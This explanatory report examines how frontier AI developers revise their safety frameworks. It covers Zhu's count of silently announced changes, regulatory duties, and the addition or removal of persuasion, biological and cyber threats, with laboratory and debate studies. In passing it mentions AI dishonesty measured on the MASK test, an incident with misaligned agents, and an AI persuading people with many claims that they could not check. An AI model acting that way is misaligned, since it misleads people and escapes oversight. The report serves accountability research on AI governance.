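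METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that five days later Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

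METR had seen a private version of the report and other internal data, and it concluded that the public version understated how much Anthropic's research was speeding up (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Anthropic could also redact METR's findings, and its redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

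Anthropic also narrowed access to the full Risk Report inside the company. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could read it. Version 3.4 guarantees full access for at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic announced the change and explained that some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

### What the law requires

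The European Union and California both regulate how developers revise their frameworks. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months. When they update it, they must include a change log describing how and why it changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

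California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. If they make a "material modification", which the law doesn't define, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it is unclear what would count as one.

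A developer can meet both duties without listing what it changed. For example, it could write that it has made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive so that they can keep up with research. This explains how and why the framework changed, but a reader still has to work out which of several dozen requirements are now looser. The fines may also encourage developers to promise less, because they apply when a developer breaks its own promises.

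Anthropic handles these duties in its Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document it amended in June. Its itemised change log covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. However, Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from the portal where it publishes them, so outsiders cannot check the log against the texts.

### How Zhu measured silent revision

A silent revision is a material change to a safety framework that the developer's account of the revision does not identify. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure how common such changes are.

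Zhu collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers, nine companion documents, and everything the developers had published about their revisions. Seven of the developers had more than one version, making 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Developers had published redlines for five pairs, itemised lists of changes for six, and prose explanations for four. Zhu found no explanation of any kind for the other four, all from xAI.

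Some developers had also replaced files without giving them new version numbers, nine times in total. Most of these edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta deleted the phrases "most advanced" and "match or" from its framework's statement of scope. The framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

Zhu traced twelve of the pairs commitment by commitment. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, however loosely, so "we will test" and "we may test" both count. For each one, Zhu recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, moved it to another document, or added it. A change was material if it altered any of the following:

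- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who has to act
- how firmly it binds the developer
- what the developer discloses
- what follows from a test result

Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, and renumbering a section is not.

Zhu then classified each change by whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Zhu called a change "announced" if they would, "partly announced" if the developer mentioned the commitment or its group but not the direction or substance of the change, and "silent" otherwise.

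Microsoft only partly disclosed one change to its framework. It used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve the framework, and in 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. Microsoft wrote in its change log that it was "adjusting the update cadence" to match regulation, but didn't say that the discussions would be less frequent. The legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary rule.

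Let *M* be the number of material changes in a revision, *S* the number that were silent and *P* the number that were partly announced. Zhu calculates two rates:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

The strict rate counts a vague mention as silence, and the lenient rate gives the developer credit for it.

### OpenAI's first revision

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2, with a twelve-item change log, in April 2025. Zhu found 42 material changes between the two versions: OpenAI had weakened, removed or moved 30 commitments, strengthened two and added ten.

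OpenAI announced 18 of the changes and partly announced another 14. One of the 18, which the change log states directly, lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection.

The change log does not mention the remaining ten changes. In the trial version, OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. Version 2 leaves the decision on third-party evaluation to OpenAI, and none of the change log's twelve items mentions the difference. The log also omits a new footnote under which models derived from one below OpenAI's "High" threshold, for example by fine-tuning or compressing it, will not ordinarily need additional safety measures.

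The strict rate is (10 + 14) / 42, or 0.57, and the lenient rate is 10 / 42, or 0.24. A reader of the change log would have learned clearly about fewer than half of the changes and found at least a hint of about three-quarters.

The latest revisions by four of Anthropic's competitors, as of September 2026, compare as follows:

| Developer | Latest framework | What it published about the changes | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Announced / partly / silent |
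|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | List of 12 items | 42 | 30 | 18 / 14 / 10 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | List of 6 items | 27 | 6 | 14 / 10 / 3 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | List of 7 items | 81 | 11 | 27 / 20 / 34 |
| xAI | Framework of June 2026 | Nothing that Zhu found | 44 | 24 | not applicable |

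Google DeepMind's revision has the lowest strict rate of any that Zhu measured, at 0.48. But the company fully announced none of the six changes that weakened a commitment, compared with eight of the ten that strengthened one. Its previous revision, in 2025, made responsibility harder to trace by replacing the names of three councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

Meta openly reported one of its most important changes, listing the old and new rules side by side in its change log. Its earlier framework ruled out releasing a model that reached the "high" risk threshold, while the new one allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

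xAI had previously set a numerical limit, under which a model had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In June 2026 it replaced the limit with a general statement about acceptable risk. SB 53 was already in force by then, but whether xAI broke it depends partly on what the law means by a material modification.

### The pooled results

Eight of the traced revisions came with an account from the developer, and they contained 392 material changes. Zhu's counts break down like this:

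| | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 57 | 69 | 61 | 187 |
| Strengthened | 26 | 12 | 16 | 54 |
| New | 57 | 53 | 41 | 151 |
| All | 140 | 134 | 118 | 392 |

The strict rate for all eight revisions together is 64%, and the lenient rate is 30%.

To study whether revisions strengthened or weakened existing commitments, Zhu added xAI's four revisions and excluded new commitments. Developers weakened, removed or moved 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially. If each of the 173 new commitments counts as a gain, losses make up slightly less than half of all the changes. Neither count shows whether the frameworks have become weaker overall, because a new promise to publish a summary doesn't make up for a lost promise to withhold a dangerous model.

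Developers were also less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers omitted weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but when they mentioned a weakening, they were more often vague about it.

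By a standard test, a gap as large as the strict one would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. That test treats every change as independent, but changes in the same revision share an author and a change log, so comparing whole revisions is safer. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, and a fair coin would give at least seven heads in eight tosses about 3.5% of the time. Some of those seven results are fragile, since OpenAI's revision had only two strengthenings to compare and three others had only four each. The pattern is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

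### Structural secrecy or decoupling?

Structural secrecy should leave gaps in both directions, while decoupling should mostly obscure weakenings. Zhu finds signs of both.

Developers mentioned a third of the changes only as part of a group. Zhu sees this as structural secrecy, which can occur without anyone trying to hide anything. The people who write a change log tend to describe the revision as they planned it, theme by theme. They may write that the company made its safeguards more flexible without listing the individual commitments that this affected.

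That doesn't explain why developers were vaguer about weakenings, which Zhu attributes to decoupling.

Neither result shows that anyone meant to mislead, because Zhu measured only what a reader could learn from the published account, not why the writer left something out. An employee who spent months designing a new kind of report may describe it at length out of enthusiasm and give little thought to the rule it replaced.

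The difference in direction may also have a more ordinary explanation. Developers may relax many commitments at once for a single reason, which is easy to sum up in a sentence, but tighten them one at a time. Even a developer with nothing to gain would then report weakening vaguely. Researchers would have to recount the same revisions with the bulk changes separated out before they could attribute the difference to decoupling.

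### Would a better change log help?

Anthropic's version 3.0 came with the longest explanation in the sample, at more than 14,000 words. Anthropic (2026) said it would discuss "some of the thinking behind the changes", and it did explain why it no longer promised to pause on its own if competitors carried on. But 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were silent under the strict reading, and 27 were silent even under the lenient one.

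Across the eight revisions, longer explanations went with only slightly lower rates of silence. Zhu found a stronger association with the number of separate items in the account, but it nearly vanished when Zhu adjusted for the number of material changes. Zhu contrasts Microsoft, which listed six items and had a strict rate of silence of 86%, with OpenAI, which listed twelve and had a rate of 57%. But Microsoft made 21 material changes and OpenAI made 42, so both listed one item for every 3.5 changes. Itemised lists had a slightly lower strict rate than prose (61% against 70%), but with only eight revisions that difference could easily be chance.

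A redline does reveal material changes, though partly by definition, since it marks every edit. Zhu checked this on Anthropic's version 3.1, which Anthropic had described as mostly clarification. The revision had five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marked all five, but a reader with only the change log and the company's update page would have missed one and got an incomplete account of another. However, the redline did not show which edits mattered, and Anthropic did not state in writing whether two of the five changes strengthened or weakened a commitment.

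Zhu therefore proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Such a list would be easy to produce for a revision like version 3.1. Readers most need it for a complete rewrite like version 3.0, where almost every sentence is new and a redline would be little use, but it would also take more work to produce.

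There is no sign in the record so far that the existing duties have helped. The combined strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups, and eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

Developers can keep better records. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or changed. One goal was to build an in-house method for finding ways round its safeguards that would match everything outsiders had found in return for cash rewards. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a target of January 2027, declared it complete in October, and kept the original text so that readers can judge whether it was met.

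### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. The same model repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined every entry where a repeat disagreed. Fresh copies of the model coded the disputed entries again without seeing the earlier answers, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty.

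These checks show that language models can apply Zhu's rules fairly consistently, but not that the rules are right or that a person without Zhu's expectations would have reached the same answers. The Claude models were also assessing changes made by their own developer, whose two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. There is no particular sign of favouritism, but human coders could easily test for it with the materials Zhu has released.

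The models' ratings matched Zhu's almost completely on which changes were material, but less closely on whether the developer had announced them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the two other models scored about 0.6 on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

The disagreements affected the lenient rate more than the strict one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, many changes moved from silent to partly announced, which lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that about two-thirds of changes were not clearly announced is therefore much more reliable than the finding that 30% were not mentioned at all.

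Both rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. If a developer relaxes three related requirements and announces one, counting each requirement gives two silent changes, while counting the whole section gives none. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate dropped to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Some entries are open to dispute on other grounds. Anthropic's first version included a promise to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Zhu codes version 2.0 as silently weakening this promise, because it allowed interim measures when the required safeguards weren't ready. When Anthropic introduced version 2.0, it said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It could point out that the interim measures had to give the same level of assurance and that version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause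 training in some circumstances. The wording became more permissive, but readers could reasonably disagree about how much.

The study also has no comparison group. Nobody knows whether two-thirds would be high or low for building codes, clinical guidelines or airline safety manuals. A high rate might be normal for any long document that a small team revises in a hurry. If so, the changes would still be hard to find, but the case for an explanation specific to AI developers would be weaker.

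### Threats that are not on the list

Even a perfect change log would cover only the threats a developer had thought to include. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most developers scored close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. They listed familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but had no defined process for identifying new ones.

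It is harder to tell when a developer has lowered its standards if it never defined how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve frameworks they assessed scored below 25% on defining this, often relying on words like "severe" or "acceptable". A developer that has promised to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 has to change the number to relax that limit, but if it has only promised to keep the risk "acceptable", it can accept more risk without any edit that a change log or redline would show. They also found that most frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision about steps such as pausing development.

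The scores measure what developers have promised in writing, not how well they keep those promises or what else they do. A developer might search hard for new threats without saying so. The scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria are modelled on rules that established industries wrote after learning from decades of accidents. But Stelling and colleagues calculate that a developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low marks.

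Six of the twelve developers have replaced their frameworks since the study appeared in December 2025, and the scores don't apply to the new versions. In at least one respect, Anthropic's framework has moved further from what Stelling and colleagues recommend. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but whose dangers were not yet clear. It dropped the promise in version 3.0, and Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's explanation. Version 3.4 requires each Risk Report to give the criteria Anthropic used to choose which threats to assess. Outsiders can use these criteria to argue that Anthropic should have assessed another threat, but they have to identify that threat themselves.

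## Which misuse threats AI developers added, dropped or kept

AI developers have both added persuasion to their lists of threats and removed it, while biological weapons and cyberattacks have stayed on most lists since the first safety frameworks. These threats differ greatly in how long they take to assess. A developer can find out within hours whether a model can break into a computer system. Finding out whether a model helps a beginner in a laboratory takes months, and perhaps nobody will ever establish whether one swayed an election.

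### GPT-2 and the fear of cheap disinformation

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage in fluent English. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news stories, impersonate others online and write spam. OpenAI assumed that the labour of writing limited how much disinformation people could spread, and that a model that could write at almost no cost would remove that limit.

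OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, watched for misuse in between, and released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of any. This was only weak evidence that nobody had misused GPT-2 during the nine months of staged release, because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with a model they had downloaded, and a fake article written by a machine can look much like one written by a person. Releasing the model in stages did at least give OpenAI the chance to stop before releasing the full version, which it could not have undone.

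### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The trial version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from late 2023, made persuasion one of four "tracked" categories in which the company would test its most advanced models. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the top threshold, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. The trial rules barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still rated "high" in any category after safeguards. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three categories.

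OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among the framework's risks on 7 February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments. On 15 April it removed the category. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- plausible: there is a causal route from the capability to severe harm
- measurable: tests can closely follow the potential for that harm
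- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage
- net new: nobody could cause it at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they failed to meet. It also argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle persuasion through its published rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

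The last two criteria are more likely reasons for removing persuasion than severity or measurability. Propaganda existed long before 2021, and a false belief usually spreads slowly enough for others to contradict it. Severity alone can't explain the removal, because the trial version defined catastrophic harm similarly and still included persuasion. Measurability can't explain it either, since OpenAI had been measuring persuasion for over a year.

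This argument is coherent, but it rests on a definition, and OpenAI published no result showing that persuasive models were less dangerous than it had feared. Fortune (2025) reported praise for the new framework's clearer categories and criticism of the removal of persuasion. Mowshowitz found the reasoning unconvincing, and noted that a response generated by OpenAI's o3 model included a recommendation to restore persuasion, at least as a research category. A chatbot's output is poor evidence about policy, but the suggestion was reasonable, because OpenAI had just created research categories for dangers that did not yet meet the criteria and had left persuasion out of those too.

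The measures that replaced the persuasion category mostly apply after release. OpenAI can ban a campaign it catches using its models to deceive voters. But the new framework would not require OpenAI to test whether a model was persuasive enough to cross the old threshold, or to delay the release if it was.

The same revision moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked categories to the research categories. OpenAI reasoned that the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, that the materials are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. The last reason resembles the American planners' argument for leaving fire out of their damage estimates, since in both cases a serious effect got less weight because it was hard to measure. OpenAI has a better excuse than the planners, because it promised to keep researching the problem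 and because the physical obstacles to building a nuclear weapon don't depend on the information a model can provide.

### Google DeepMind's opposite decision

On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework. The new capability level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The company did not announce that any model had reached this level. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a representative said the company had developed new evaluations that included human participants.

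Google DeepMind (2026) described its method the following March. Researchers record what participants think about a subject, then randomly assign them to an AI told to steer them, an AI not told to, or a comparison group with no AI. They then measure participants' attitudes again and observe their behaviour. The method measures separately how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries. Google DeepMind still called the capability level "exploratory" and kept it in version 3.1 of the framework, which the newsletter frontierrisk dates to 17 April 2026 in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

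The two companies moved in opposite directions, but they were also asking different questions. Google DeepMind's definition doesn't require the harm to be sudden or impossible to remedy, so gradual manipulation can qualify. It also covers only harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI's old category covered persuasion of any kind, including honest argument. A company can more easily defend a rule against harmful manipulation than one against its product being convincing. New evidence is unlikely to explain the split, since neither company published a finding between April and September that would have settled the matter.

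The two decisions may also have had different practical consequences. OpenAI was removing a category in which a "high" rating would have blocked a release, while Google DeepMind was adding an exploratory level that no model was known to have reached. Neither company gave these consequences as a reason. The divergence is evidence against simple imitation, because a company that felt safer doing what its rival did would have made a similar choice.

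### What happened when AI competed with expert persuaders

The best evidence on persuasion came after both decisions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

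In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Among the human persuaders, ordinary online workers could earn a bonus of only £10, while the others competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the ten proposals and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

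| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching narrowed the AI's lead by about a third, though the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

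The AI won largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a partner's claims were false. OpenAI's worry about the quantity of machine-written text therefore looks sounder than it did when GPT-2 came out in 2019, although here the quantity mattered within a single conversation.

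In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among those from the first three experiments who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

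Under OpenAI's criteria, the study supports arguments both for including persuasion and for leaving it out. Persuasion is clearly measurable, and software that outargues champion debaters at any hour of the day is a good candidate for "net new". But the effects mostly faded, and there is no known way for a shift of a few points in opinion on British policy to lead to thousands of deaths. OpenAI could still leave persuasion out, but it would have to rely on the criteria of severity and permanence.

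These results make Google DeepMind's addition look more prescient, but they don't fully vindicate it. The participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger about 14 minutes of attention, which few voters would do. The experiments also tested persuasion in general, which includes changing someone's mind with true facts and so isn't always manipulation. Repeated conversations might make an effect last, but the study did not test this.

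### The beginner with a virus

Developers have changed their threat models for biological weapons less. The main one has been a person who wants to cause an epidemic but lacks the skill, and who uses an AI model in place of an expert teacher. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives someone with only a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did.

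*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this scenario "lone wolf epidemic terrorism". It identifies three technical barriers that currently make such an attack very unlikely, and proposes thresholds for when AI has begun to lower them. It warns that this is one narrow route to harm, and that anthrax and state weapons programmes need separate analysis.

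In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards it had not used before. These included stronger protection against theft of the model and filters to block help with weapons. In Anthropic's own trial, written plans for acquiring a weapon had scored about 2.5 times as high when people used Opus 4 as when they had only the internet.

War on the Rocks (2026) later wrote that Anthropic had reported Opus 4 could significantly improve novices' ability to plan bioweapon production. Anthropic's claim was weaker, because it had not determined that the model crossed the threshold, only that it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. By the benchmark for when to revise, Anthropic was right not to wait for proof.

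OpenAI similarly strengthened its safeguards the next month, in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

### A test in a real laboratory

Written plans are a poor guide to whether someone can do the work. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested practical ability in a laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and set them five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is a standard tool in gene therapy.

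The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the people who assessed their samples did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is very weak evidence that either group did better. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without.

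The AI group also got further. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, the researchers pooled the evidence and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI group thought less of AI in the eighth week than in the second.

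The trial had too little statistical power to detect a moderate effect. Its designers expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core sequence, but almost everyone found the work harder than expected. If AI really raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the improvement only about a third of the time.

The study's other limits could make it overstate or understate the risk. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to obtain dangerous materials, and performed the tasks separately, so even those who finished were far from making a weapon by themselves. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and developers have since released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case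 estimate.

The trial gives developers reason to be less confident that good scores on written biology tests mean real help to beginners, but it isn't strong enough to justify removing safeguards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with senior AI executives at Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter in June 2026 that warned of bioweapons developed with AI and called for more safeguards.

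Keeping the threat model was reasonable, but no practical trial can rule out a small chance of a terrible outcome, so a developer that keeps a safeguard until a trial does will keep it for ever. The reasoning behind the rule about shoes at airports had the same weakness. A developer should decide beforehand what result would persuade it to relax a safeguard.

### Is the lone attacker the right attacker?

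In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (TIME, February 2026), Hersman and Nelson argued that developers were guarding against too few kinds of attack. They wrote that the field was "overly focused" on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist". They accepted that pandemics deserve attention, but thought that states, terrorist groups, chemical weapons, explosives and diseases that don't spread between people were getting much less than they should.

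Hersman and Nelson's main technical argument was that assessing a model's risk for one kind of weapon can't replace assessing it for another. Making a nerve agent involves different steps from making a virus, so a model might be useless for one and helpful for the other. They also worried about missing early signs, because someone who tries to use AI for a chemical attack today may be practising for a biological one. Companies lack the classified intelligence to judge who might attempt such attacks, and governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users, so Hersman and Nelson proposed that companies and governments work together.

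OpenAI's framework gives the complaint some support. It puts biological and chemical threats in a single category, and OpenAI states in a footnote that it will prioritise biological tests and use them as indicators for the whole category. Its reason, that biological weapons could do more harm, justifies testing for biological threats first but doesn't make the results informative about chemical ones.

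In a reply, *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni questioned whether any of these attackers would choose this route. He argued that a violent loner could buy a rifle instead, and that a state with a weapons programme already has anthrax and plague, so it has little need of a novel disease. He challenged anyone to name a terrorist group with such ambitions. He also thought models could help with only some of the work, since the attacker would still have to obtain a suitable pathogen and spread it effectively. He would rather spend money on natural pandemics and laboratory security.

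Mauroni and the developers are partly talking about different things. The developers test what an attacker could do with a model, while Mauroni doubts that anyone would try. If hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, even large uplift adds little risk. But intent is hard to forecast, and one capable person who wanted to start an epidemic would be enough.

Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax in 1993 and harmed nobody, which supports Mauroni's point about practical obstacles. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people, which supports Hersman and Nelson's point about groups and chemicals.

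Anthropic has since shifted its focus partly away from the lone beginner. Its policy now separates non-novel weapons, where the concern is people with basic technical training, from novel ones, where it is a well-funded team. Anthropic redefined the threshold for novel weapons three months after the TIME article appeared, but there is no sign that it was responding to the criticism. The earlier version already covered state programmes. The laboratory trial doesn't test the novel-weapons threshold, because a novice's struggle to grow cells is little evidence of how much the same model could help a team of recent PhDs. The policy's two categories also leave out most of the lesser weapons that Hersman and Nelson had in mind.

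### From "High" to "Critical" in cyber

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit attacks today, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

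In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cyber for the first time. It did this for GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done for biology. Outside tests had already shown that models were improving at cyber tasks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that models completed half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It had also tested the first model to complete tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. The length of the tasks that models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months.

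On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. On 1 September OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

The published evidence on cyberattacks is more direct than the evidence on persuasion or biology. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious browser flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

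These results come from OpenAI's own evaluation, and they cover fewer targets than the "many" critical systems in the threshold. OpenAI may have had further evidence or chosen to be cautious. The Institute's 2025 figures make rapid progress credible, but they predate Astra, so they can't confirm that it is Critical. None of these tests show how much damage attackers would do, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first.

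OpenAI kept its threat model here. It had described both thresholds in April 2025, and in 2026 it revised only its estimate of how close its models were to reaching them. That estimate was easier to revise than a judgement about persuasion, because an attack on a test system has a clear result, and the developer sees it before anyone outside is harmed.

The rules for acting on the estimate were less ready. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and had committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the rewriting on 18 August, when Astra was already under suspicion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day,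 linked the company's work on stronger safeguards to the Astra results and to an incident involving misaligned agents.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, then continued smaller projects under stricter controls. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI declared Astra Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient on the same day, then released it two days later. At first, OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

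The table groups these decisions by the evidence the developer had published at the time. "Retention under uncertainty" means that a developer kept treating a threat as serious, or added precautions against it, when the evidence was not enough to determine how serious it was.

| Decision | Published basis at the time | Category |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-2 in full, November 2019 | Nine months without strong evidence of misuse | Evidence-led revision, on thin evidence |
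| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | Five new criteria, no test showing less danger | Revision without published evidence |
| OpenAI moves nuclear and radiological threats to research, April 2025 | Physical barriers, and the difficulty of studying classified work | Revision without published evidence |
| Anthropic adopts ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Tests that could no longer rule out the danger | Retention under uncertainty |
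| Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, September 2025 | A definition, no model shown to have reached the level | Revision without published evidence |
| OpenAI treats a model as High in cyber, February 2026 | Precaution as capabilities rose | Retention under uncertainty |
| Developers keep the novice biological attacker after the laboratory trial, 2026 | No significant uplift, but a moderate effect still possible | Retention under uncertainty |
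| Anthropic redefines its novel-weapons threshold, May 2026 | One line in a change log, with a fuller account in August | Revision without published evidence |
| OpenAI declares Astra Critical in cyber, September 2026 | Working attacks in the company's own tests | Evidence-led revision |

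## How developers' assumptions about AI agents changed

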